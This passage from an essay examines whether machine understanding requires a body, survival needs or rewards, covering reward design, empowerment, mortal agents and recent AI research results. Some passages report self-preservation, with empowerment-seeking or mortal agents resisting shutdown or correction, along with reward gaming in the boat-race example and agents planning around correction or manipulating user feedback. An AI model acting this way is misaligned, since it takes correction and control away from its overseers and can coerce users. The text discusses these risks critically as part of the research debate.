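Patel also pointed out that models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that such a model seems to have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton agreed that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He added that mathematics is a special case, because the permitted steps are known in advance, whereas in the physical world a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions. The distinction is reasonable, but Sutton has given up the claim that language models can't have goals. His remaining claim is about how far training with rewards can take them outside mathematics.

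They disagreed most sharply about children. Patel thinks children learn a great deal by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out every step of the hunt alone, including how to prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called this kind of learning a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said he thinks imitation can't be basic because nobody can tell a child how to move her tongue to say "Paris", even though a teacher can tell her that it's the capital of France. Javed, Sutton's former student, added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out.

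This is a good argument that nobody learns to speak purely by copying, but it doesn't explain how the child learned about France, which she did by being told. Sutton calls language "a small veneer" and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right about intelligence in general, but the original question was what gives words their meaning, and squirrels don't use words. Sutton's theory, like the enactivists' account of bacteria, describes something that existed long before language, and he still has to show that language depends on it.

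### Rewards from the world instead of from judges

David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton proposed that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to the usual way of rewarding LLMs, in which a person judges whether an answer is good before anyone has found out what it leads to. They call this "human prejudgement".

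Silver and Sutton prefer rewards that depend on the results of an action, which they call grounded. In their example, a person can give a cake recipe a grounded reward by baking the cake and saying whether it tastes good, but an expert who marks the recipe after only reading it does not. A health assistant could get grounded rewards from a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor could get them from exam results.

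Silver and Sutton expect prejudgement to limit what a system can discover, since it can't learn a strategy that the judges underrate. A system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved past each of these views by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system would have to do the same.

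Grounded rewards also help with the objection that training teaches a model what its judges believe, including false beliefs such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A reward based on resting heart rate, for example, measures something that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If selection gives a model's states their meaning, grounded rewards are a better basis than ratings for states about the world.

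One of their main examples fits Patel's position as well as Sutton's. AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems, began with around a hundred thousand proofs based on human work. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. Its experience built on human knowledge, as Patel had suggested for LLMs. By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Javed told Sequoia Capital that any amount of pretraining is fine, as long as the system keeps learning afterwards.

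Sutton said that a machine that learns from experience might be a robot but "could live entirely on the internet". It might route packets of data and get better at avoiding delays, or it might be an assistant that learns what its user wants. A late packet is a consequence of the router's choice, just as a broken cup is a consequence of dropping it. Sutton treats animals as a source of ideas and doesn't think AI has to resemble them. Like the defenders of embodiment, he believes that a learner must act and see what happens, but he doesn't share their belief that it needs a physical body or Jonas's belief that it needs a life to lose.

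### What makes a reward intrinsic

Sutton told Patel that the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome, is arbitrary. A chess program is rewarded for winning, and a squirrel's reward might have to do with nuts. This raises the problem of the castaway's mushrooms again, because a robot that loses points for picking a poisonous one is only following a scoring rule that somebody else chose. If reward is supposed to explain why anything is good or bad for the learner, it matters where the reward comes from.

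Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) show in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that all rewards in animals are internal. When a squirrel eats a nut, its own brain produces the reward signal, even though textbook diagrams draw reward as arriving from the environment. Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards therefore can't be told apart by whether they come from inside or outside the learner.

Psychologists instead call a person extrinsically motivated when she acts for a particular result, such as pay, and intrinsically motivated when she acts because the activity is interesting or enjoyable. Intrinsic rewards also differ from rewards learned by association, such as money, which becomes rewarding because it has brought food and other good things. An animal can enjoy exploring even if exploring has never led to a meal. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution made exploration and play rewarding from the start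 because these activities helped the animal's ancestors reproduce.

They turn this into a definition, which starts with a learner and a range of environments it might be born into. A fitness function scores each complete life, as reproductive success does in nature. The learner never sees this score and learns only from its reward function. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments. Evolution therefore selects what an animal finds rewarding, and the animal learns how to get it during its life.

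To test this, they simulated an agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, in positions that changed from one life to the next. The agent's fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry, but a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, over lives of up to 75,000 steps.

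The best reward function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two values mattered most, and the difference between them is in effect a 0.04 penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst in some way. But if relief from thirst was too rewarding, agents stayed hydrated and ate too little.

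So the fittest agents disliked thirst for its own sake, although thirst did not count directly towards their fitness. An agent with unlimited foresight would not need this dislike, because it could work out that water is a means to food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, that a designer can do better by giving an agent with limited abilities goals that differ from the designer's own.

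### Curiosity and bodily need

A second experiment by Singh and colleagues produced something like play. Their agent could open two boxes, but could eat only in the single step when a box was half open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger less when one box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward function practised opening the boxes while they were empty and were ready when the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

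These agents would have kept preferring half-open boxes however well they understood them, whereas curiosity in the usual sense depends on what the learner already knows. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe an early computer model by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a learner gets an internal reward that depends on how boring its surroundings are. The learner avoids places it can predict perfectly and places too random for it ever to learn to predict.

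Unlike curiosity, a bodily need such as hunger depends on the state of the body, and it returns every day even if the animal has nothing left to learn about food. A program without a body could have Schmidhuber's kind of curiosity, which is a reward tied to its own learning. Sutton told Patel that he would include a similar reward for coming to understand the environment better. A learner can therefore have its own source of reward that doesn't give it anything it needs to survive.

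### Hunger as a formula

A fixed reward for food can't be right for an animal, because the tenth pancake is worth less than the first. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate the reward from the animal's internal state. Homeostasis means keeping variables such as temperature and blood sugar within the range the body needs. Each variable has a level and a setpoint, which is its ideal value. The animal's drive *D* measures how far it is from all its setpoints together:

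*D* = (sum of |setpoint − level|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces *D*. The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive rises. Keramati and Gutkin find that the formula fits animal behaviour when *n* > *m* > 1.

If food is the only variable, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the deficit. An animal six units short of food has a drive of 36. Two units of food reduce the deficit to four and the drive to 16, so the food is worth 20. For an animal only two units short, the same food reduces the drive from 4 to 0 and is worth 4. For an animal with no deficit, the food overshoots the setpoint by two units and raises the drive from 0 to 4, so it is worth −4.

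With water as a second variable, the value of food also depends on how much water the animal lacks. If the animal is two units short of food but has all the water it needs, two units of food are still worth 4. If it is also six units short of water, the drive before eating is the square root of 2⁴ + 6⁴, or about 36.2, and eating reduces it only to 36, so the same food is worth about 0.2. This agrees with experiments in which a strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying other needs.

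The formula also explains behaviour that a simple thermostat can't produce. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves up when the signal came. When the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, warming up in advance earns more reward because it keeps the total deviation from the setpoint smaller. They also prove that, for an animal that values sooner rewards above later ones, the same behaviour maximises reward and minimises deviation from the setpoints.

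An animal can't wait for digestion before it learns whether food was good, so it has to estimate the benefit from taste and smell. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals want saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will relieve their hunger. Animals can also underestimate a benefit. When pressing a key sends water through a tube straight into a thirsty animal's stomach, the water relieves its thirst, but the animal doesn't learn to press the key.

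This comes close to supplying what the theory of meaning lacked, because the sweet taste now in a sense represents something incorrectly, and the standard comes from the animal's own condition instead of from a judge. But anyone can run the formula on a laptop with a variable named "food" that measures nothing. The programmer chose the setpoint, and the program keeps running whatever the variable's value. Parisi's robot has the same problem, since its hunger was an input that the designer called hunger. If the variable measured the charge in a robot's battery, and the robot stopped when the battery ran out, the deficit would be real. The formula describes how a need should affect behaviour, but whether there is a need depends on what the variable measures.

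### Empowerment

Hunger and thirst are specific to certain bodies, so some researchers have looked for an intrinsic reward that any agent could have. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people say it is better to own, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to keep one's options open. Empowerment, an intrinsic reward that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures those options in bits.

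It treats the path from an agent's actions to what it later senses as a communication channel, like a telephone line. Mutual information measures how much we would learn about the later sensation if we knew which action the agent had taken. Empowerment is the channel capacity, the highest value that this quantity can reach for any mix of actions:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of *I*(actions; later sensations)

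Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that when outcomes are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. A robot that can go through four doors into four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the rooms look identical to its sensors, only three outcomes count and it has about 1.6 bits. If all the doors are locked, everything it tries has the same result, and it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

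A dead agent also has zero empowerment, because its actions change nothing. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid death without a separate instruction to survive. But Salge and colleagues point out that, unlike a curious learner, it would be content to know little about its surroundings as long as its empowerment there was high.

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as the kind of value that enactivists wanted an artificial agent to have for itself. Empowerment doesn't refer to any task, and the agent can calculate it from a model of how its actions affect its sensors. They concede that seeking empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious, and that this precariousness has to come from the agent's dependence on its surroundings. They also accept that a robot that maintains its empowerment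 would try to stop people from switching it off, since it has no empowerment while it is off, even with a full battery.

A designer still has to decide what counts as an outcome. In the definition used in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects which parts of the future the agent seeks to control. The choice makes a big difference. A prisoner with a remote control for 1,024 television channels has 10 bits of empowerment over the screen, while being able to choose whether to leave the prison would add only one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment may give her broad control over things irrelevant to her goals instead of letting her achieve them all.

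Empowerment is therefore a useful measure of control, but it leaves out what the control is for. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) calculates the influence of LLM-based agents from records of their behaviour, as an indication of how capable they are. An agent can score highly on this measure without wanting empowerment.

### Agents that can die

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) combines these ideas in a proposal for mortal agents. The group includes Damasio, who had earlier proposed soft robots, and Daniel Polani, who helped develop the concept of empowerment.

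The agent Christov-Moore and colleagues propose is part of the world it acts in, so the world can damage its sensors, its motors and the processes that make its decisions. It can also enter states from which it can't return. In an ordinary simulation, the program usually resets an agent that dies, so dying only means a low score. Christov-Moore and colleagues want their agent to have a homeostatic drive to keep itself going and a drive to maximise its empowerment over long periods. They think it would have to learn how the world works in general, because it could not predict which abilities it would need. To study this in simulation, they suggest making an agent's vision blur when its energy is low, or its motors weaken with wear.

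They also expect such agents to care about others. Other agents can open up or close off many of an agent's options, so the agent often benefits from keeping them able to act. Over time, they argue, an agent may treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself.

The evidence they cite for this is mixed. In one simulation, an agent that took a "pet's" position into account gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that the pet could move around more. In another study, two agents both had to maintain homeostasis. Agents that could only see their partner's need did not help. They helped only when the researchers had built the partner's deviation from its setpoint into the agent's own drive, which in the formula above would mean adding the partner's hunger to the sum. That result suggests that vulnerability alone doesn't produce care and that designers have to build it in. An agent that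 helps a partner only to keep its own options open also has no reason to continue when the partner becomes a burden.

Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share our priorities. Both replies are guesses, and the danger of an agent with no stake in the world is not obviously a reason to build a vulnerable one.

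### Whether LLMs have rewards of their own

Sutton's claim that LLMs have no goal fits pretraining much better than the later training, in which developers reward LLMs for answers that people prefer and for results that a computer can check. Silver and Sutton criticize human ratings as prejudgement. Checkable results are closer to what they want, since a program that an LLM writes either passes its tests or fails them. They also say that the transition to learning from experience may already have begun.

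Neither kind of reward depends on the LLM's own condition. If a program it wrote crashes, training adjusts its weights, but the LLM is no hungrier or closer to breaking down. The rewards could still be the LLM's own even though somebody else chose them. Nobody chooses to like sugar, and on Singh and colleagues' account evolution selected that liking because it made people's ancestors fitter. A clearer difference is that people keep their reward systems for life, while developers usually calculate an LLM's rewards only during training. The finished model keeps the habits those rewards produced but has no channel for new rewards. Developers could add one, for example by rewarding the model for learning something new. That would meet the requirement for an intrinsic reward channel, but it would not give the model a body or make it mortal.

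It is less clear that understanding requires a system to keep learning while it is in use. Sutton thinks it is absurd to call a system an expert if its weights never change while people are using it. But in a footnote to their paper, Silver and Sutton count adapting to feedback within the current context as reinforcement learning. In that sense, an LLM that runs its code, reads the error message and tries a different fix is learning by trial and error, at least until the session ends.

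Someone with severe amnesia who can't form lasting new memories may still follow a conversation, and she knows what "poisonous" means as well as she did before. So someone can understand a word without still being able to learn anything permanently. Sutton could answer that she learned the word from experience when her memory still worked. That is true, but then the objection is to how a model was trained rather than to its fixed weights.

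Continued learning matters more when circumstances change. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. Likewise, a new employee learns the habits of a particular client, which no training set could have contained. Notes and long contexts can replace some of this learning, but Sutton and Javed don't think they can replace all of it.

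Javed mentions a partial exception already in use. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, updates its models' weights using data from many users at once. Updating a model on one person's experience is harder because each new example can damage what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved by giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move, and by continually adding new random units to try out. Javed expects this would require training a new model from scratch. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems.

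### The problem of choosing the reward

Silver and Sutton suggest letting users guide what these systems are rewarded for. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct the network over time. They think this could catch mistakes early, though they say there is no guarantee. For example, if an agent were rewarded for making paperclips, its reward could be changed before it used up the Earth's resources.

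Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody knows how to choose such rewards safely. A very capable agent might find that the surest way to raise a user's step count is to force the user to walk. Adjusting the mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps won't help if every mixture leads to something similar when an agent pursues it hard enough. The agent may also learn to pursue something other than what its reward function rewards. People, for example, avoid addictive drugs that their brains would find highly rewarding. This is sensible for them, but it would alarm an engineer who had designed their rewards and expected to predict their behaviour.

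Researchers can usually fix such problems today. When an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course, researchers could change the rewards. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Silver and Sutton propose correcting agents through user feedback, but an agent could learn to manipulate that too.

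The objection assumes that reward and experience produce very capable agents, and would be weaker if they didn't, so it doesn't count against the idea that they produce understanding. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, partly because some people are both very capable and kind, and he believes that human brains learn from rewards too. Something in those rewards makes them care about other people's welfare, but nobody yet understands it well enough to copy it.

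## The view that neither a body nor a need to survive is required

Sutton thinks that a mind needs rewards but could exist entirely on the internet. Chalmers argues that even the internet connection is unnecessary, because a being could think without ever having sensed anything. Others argue that survival is only one goal among many, or that the symbol grounding problem comes from a mistaken theory of meaning. If they are right, bodies and the need to survive may explain how people came to understand things, but a machine could come to understand them in some other way.

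### Thinkers without senses

Aquinas held that nothing gets into the intellect without first having been in the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, attacks a general version of this claim, according to which a being can think only if it can sense or once could. He counts feelings from inside the body as senses, so his target includes many theories that base thought on the body. (Aquinas himself made an exception for angels.)

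The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air. He can't see anything, no breeze touches him, and his limbs are spread so that they don't touch each other. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists, though he would know nothing of his own limbs. The man thinks without sensing, but he has working eyes that he isn't using, so the story doesn't show that a creature without senses could think.

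Chalmers therefore imagines a "pure thinker", which has never been able to sense and has no mental images. He doubts that any human has been one, since a baby born with no senses would probably never learn to think. But we can imagine an AI system with no inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This doesn't seem contradictory. Chalmers holds that anything we can conceive of is possible unless there is a particular reason to think it isn't, so he looks for such reasons.

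Scientists might discover that all human thinking consists of some process that needs the senses. They could then say that the pure thinker isn't thinking but doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks. He also accepts that theories tying concepts to the senses, the surroundings or the body are each plausible for some thoughts. Someone who has never seen colours doesn't fully grasp "red", for example, and Putnam's arguments suggest that thinking about water requires some connection with water. But it doesn't follow that every thought is like this, and it is hard to say what a being would have to touch or see to think about the number two.

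Needing senses for some concepts is different from needing them for any thought. A pure thinker could think about itself, about logic and about causes. It could suppose that something else is causing its thoughts. If it could observe those thoughts, it might develop a small science of their patterns. But it could not fully grasp "loud" or "painful", and it could not know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think about Barack Obama, except as whoever fits some abstract description.

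Language would extend what a being without senses could think about. If it received only text, it could learn the name "Obama" from sentences about him and then think about him, but its grasp of "red" would still be partial. Chalmers thinks an LLM would be in this position if it can think at all, which he doesn't try to prove. In his slides for a debate at New York University, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he said that LLMs don't need senses to understand in general but arguably do need them to understand some things. His answer to whether current LLMs understand was "mu", a word from Zen Buddhism that rejects the question. He suggested that they may behave as if they understand without experiencing anything, and that beyond that the question becomes one about words.

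Harnad could object that the story of the pure thinker assumes what it is supposed to show. A pocket calculator also gets two from one plus one, and few people think it judges anything. If we imagine two sealed machines running the same arithmetic program, one thinking about numbers and the other only shuffling numerals, we can't say how they would differ. After Chalmers's argument, anyone who says that thought without senses is impossible has to explain why, but the argument doesn't establish whether any actual program is a pure thinker.

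This argument also doesn't address the enactivists' main argument. Chalmers describes the enactive view as the claim that all thinking involves bodily movement, which is implausible for arithmetic. But Jonas based his argument on metabolism. Avicenna's floating man is alive and needs food to survive, and a pure thinker could be an organism too, so showing that a thinker needs no stake in its own survival requires a different argument.

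### Survival as one goal among many

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (January 2026), Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California take five established definitions of intelligence, such as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and look for properties that would satisfy all of them. They settle on motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes, and learning from experience. They define embodiment as being present in physical space, and grounding as a consistent link between symbols and things outside the symbols, which may be digital, such as a file or an account balance.

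They argue that none of the four properties needs a body:

- **Motivation** requires a system to rank some situations above others. Symbols alone don't come with a ranking, so the system needs grounding in something that can go well or badly.
- **Prediction** doesn't even need grounding, since LLMs predict text well enough to pass for people in conversation.
- **A grasp of causes** requires acting and seeing what changes. The environment has to follow consistent rules but needn't be physical. A program could delete a file and find that another program no longer runs.
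- **Learning from experience** requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs have done this in chess and Go.

Damasio, Maturana and Varela root intelligence in the regulation of life. Ma and Narayanan reply that the fact that every intelligent agent known so far has been an organism doesn't show that intelligence requires being one. They argue that animals need intelligence because survival is a difficult goal that they have to pursue for a long time in a changing world. An equally demanding goal in a rich enough digital environment could create the same need.

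This is a reasonable account of why intelligence develops. The Avida experiments support it, since having to copy themselves wasn't enough to make the programs evolve the hardest operation. But enactivists emphasize survival because they think it is what makes anything good or bad for an organism, not because it is difficult. Ma and Narayanan don't dispute this, because their definition of intelligence leaves it out. They say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Haugeland could accept that and still object that computers don't give a damn.

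Ma and Narayanan's treatment of Searle is weaker. They say interaction solves the Chinese room problem, because an agent that changes the world and sees the result can learn about causes. This is the robot reply with the internet in place of a robot's body, and Searle's man could pass web requests in and out without learning any Chinese. When critics object that computers are physical too, Ma and Narayanan answer that a computation doesn't depend on the machine that carries it out. Searle relied on the same premise when he put himself in the computer's place. To keep that premise and reject his conclusion, they would need something like the systems reply, which they don't give.

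### A business without an electricity bill

To show what intelligence without a body might look like, Ma and Narayanan describe an LLM on a server that can browse the internet, keep files as a memory and write its own tools. A cooperative person sets its goals and carries out the LLM's instructions, such as passing a website's bot check, but contributes no ideas. The person asks it to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The LLM might sell code fixes, data processing or access to small programs it has built. It would then compare the average returns and do more of whatever paid best.

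A footnote adds that computation and energy are abundant, so running the agent costs essentially nothing. The claim about bodies doesn't depend on this assumption, because an agent can lack a body whoever pays for its electricity. But the assumption sets aside the resource objection without answering it. A living thing has to get back more energy than it uses or it will die, so it has to decide what is worth doing. The agent in the example, however, could use a million dollars' worth of computation to earn ten dollars and still count as having made money.

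Suppose we drop the footnote and make the agent pay for its computing out of what it earns, so that it stops when the money runs out. It would still have no body in Ma and Narayanan's sense, but it would have something to lose, or at least come closer to it. The revised example still supports their claim that intelligence doesn't need a body, but it no longer shows that intelligence is possible without upkeep. The original example makes it easy to confuse these two requirements. The agent's dependence on its human helper matters less, since websites check for people because their owners want human customers, not because buying and selling requires a body.

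Ma and Narayanan accept that machines still find it hard to do things that people find easy, such as grasping an object, and that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. But they deny that intelligence requires such intuition. They cite the sampling theorem against the objection that digital signals carry too little of the world. A sound with no frequencies above 20,000 cycles a second can be rebuilt exactly from samples taken slightly more than 40,000 times a second, so digitizing it need not lose anything. This holds for anything someone records, but nobody has recorded most of what a cyclist's body does to stay upright.

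They also expected artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a consistent simulated world is hard to build. That concession now looks too generous, because text, code and the internet have been enough of an environment for a great deal of intellectual work.

### Meaning as use

Ma and Narayanan accept that symbols need grounding and argue about where it can come from. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann thinks that LLMs don't have a grounding problem to solve. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) starts from a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two people on separate islands chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus listens in, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It does well until a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. Bender and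 Koller say the octopus will fail here because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

Gubelmann adds two more islanders, who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listens to them for long enough, it can give good advice even though it has never encountered a stick. It needed more conversation on the right subject rather than a different kind of input. Most people couldn't give good advice about fighting a bear either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) raises a different objection, that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of communication and want to take part in it.

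Gubelmann thinks that anyone who still calls the octopus's words ungrounded, even if it gives perfect advice, is relying on a theory of meaning. On what he calls correspondence theories, a word has meaning because it maps onto things in the world, so a system that can't make that connection can't understand. Pragmatic theories, which he traces to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, explain meaning through what people do with language. "This is a dog" means something and "tkr br drkg" doesn't, because English speakers have norms for using the first to make a claim and none for using the second. On this theory, the norms are the meaning, and an LLM can infer them from the patterns they leave in what people write.

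Gubelmann also considers the vectors inside the model, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think need grounding of their own. He replies that the grounding problem arose from Fodor's theory that people think in an inner code. Since nobody speaks this code, no social norms can give it meaning. Fodor believed in the code because people can produce endless new sentences and draw inferences systematically. In 2024 Gubelmann saw no reliable evidence that LLMs could do either, and so no reason to suppose that they contain such a code. He grants that future research might provide a reason.

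This part of his argument has aged badly, and the cause is the same progress that supports the rest of it. He predicted that there would be no limit in principle to what LLMs can do with language, and so far that has held up well. But systems that now write long, correct proofs seem to draw inferences quite systematically. If Fodor's reason was a good one for people, it may now be a good one for LLMs. (It may not have been good for people.)

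Others accept that meaning depends on norms but deny that LLMs follow them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* distinguishes taking part in a practice from being a tool that the participants use. A participant makes commitments, gives reasons for them and takes responsibility if they turn out badly. When an LLM tells someone that a mushroom is safe and the person falls ill, people blame the company or the person who trusted the LLM. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes the dispute between Searle and Gubelmann in similar terms. In its account, Searle thinks that LLMs can't enter into the relations between speakers that make language meaningful, while Gubelmann thinks that those relations leave enough traces in text for a model to learn from.

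The norms for a word also cover more than its relations to other words. Part of using "red" correctly is saying it when looking at a ripe tomato and not when looking at a lime. A text-only model can describe this norm but can't follow it. So even if we accept Gubelmann's theory, such a model would have mastered only part of the use of words like "red", much as Chalmers says it would have only part of the concept. Gubelmann has a good case that this limitation doesn't make the model's words meaningless, and he leaves open whether LLMs understand.

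### How people came to understand and what understanding is

A more general objection is that the critics confuse how people acquired understanding with what understanding is. People learned "heavy" by lifting things, and their ancestors survived partly by judging weights well, but that history doesn't establish what understanding the word consists of.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the related mistake of assuming that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. Its example is a model that has learned a method of addition people don't use. If the method works for any two numbers, the model can add. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that even a conscious mind needn't work internally like an evolved human brain, as long as its inputs and outputs are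 organised in a comparable way.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take this view furthest. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they defend the view that sophisticated LLMs have understanding, beliefs and desires. They use the phrase "Games of Lacks" for arguments that LLMs can't think because they lack something thought requires, such as a body. They reply that LLMs have the thing after all or that thought doesn't require it, often by pointing to the variety of human abilities. Pointing to that variety works well against the claim that thought requires eyesight, since blind people think, but less well against the claim that it requires some kind of living body, because every person has one.

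Whether a thing's origin matters depends on what kind of thing it is. A diamond made in a laboratory is a real diamond, but a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery, because being a banknote depends partly on who printed it. Functional understanding seems to be like the diamond, since Swampman would have it from the start. Reference may be more like the banknote. Teleosemanticists openly hold that reference depends on origin, so they aren't confusing a thing's origin with its nature.

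The charge is most damaging to arguments from child development or evolutionary order. It also applies to the claim that a thinker must have sensed something in the past. In a footnote, Chalmers mentions a case like one the philosopher Peter Unger described in 1966. Someone who has lost all her senses goes on thinking, and an exact duplicate of her comes into existence without ever having sensed anything. It is hard to believe that only the original thinks. But the charge does not apply to Jonas, who was talking about the present condition of a living thing, or to Sutton's demand that a mind keep learning.

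### Research by systems without bodies

Until recently, people debating this question had to rely on thought experiments, such as ones about octopuses and angels. By late 2026, they also had a record of what systems without bodies or survival needs could do.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need up to about a day to solve one, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. One problem is to calculate a quantity in black hole physics in a four-dimensional spacetime. An earlier paper solved a similar problem in five dimensions, so the solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. This took one of the paper's own authors about a day. Two weaker AI systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as someone copying without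 understanding might.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly. With access to the internet and a computer, it solved 49 of the 50 problems, for under three dollars each on average. Without the internet it solved 46, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that it had memorised much of the physics literature. The experts first thought several of its answers were wrong, but then found mistakes in their own solutions.

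These problems extend known methods, but a mathematical result from the same autumn did much more. Multiplying two large grids of numbers, called matrices, is one of the most common operations in computing. With the school method, the work grows with the cube of the length of the grids' sides, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how mathematicians had lowered this exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the best possible value to be 2.

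In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for matrix multiplication. Human mathematicians then found their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, set out a version of the method in full. In November a second AI-generated proof showed that no method can do better. It assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether all the items in a list are different. This would eventually make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. OpenAI wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof, which passed two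 separate checking programs.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that advanced functional understanding needs a body or a struggle to survive, at least in mathematics and physics. The systems took in text and code, and they did not have to secure their own electricity. One can still argue that they inherited a grounded vocabulary from human authors, but a physics student who learns about black holes from papers inherits one too. The results also count against critics who expected a firm limit on what training on form could achieve.

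Strong performance by language models doesn't count against Searle, who allowed from the start that the room's answers might be as good as a native speaker's. In a conversation with GPT-4 that he published, Harnad told it that it doesn't understand and asked how it then performs so remarkably. His question gets harder to answer as performance improves. But Harnad is denying that GPT-4 grasps meaning, and he doesn't think performance can prove that it does.

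The results are much weaker evidence about whether reward is needed, because developers train such models with rewards as well as on text, and a program that checks proofs can supply rewards of the kind that Sutton and Silver recommend. To find out how much the rewards contribute, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without them. The results count more strongly against Sutton's further requirement that a system learn during use, since a model with fixed weights can evidently solve a research problem that is new to it.

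They provide the least evidence about whether anything matters to the model. In one set of linked problems, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 made an early mistake with a plus or minus sign that spoiled its later answers. A student might lie awake over such a mistake, but as far as anyone can tell, the model was no worse off for it.

### Whether mathematics is a special case

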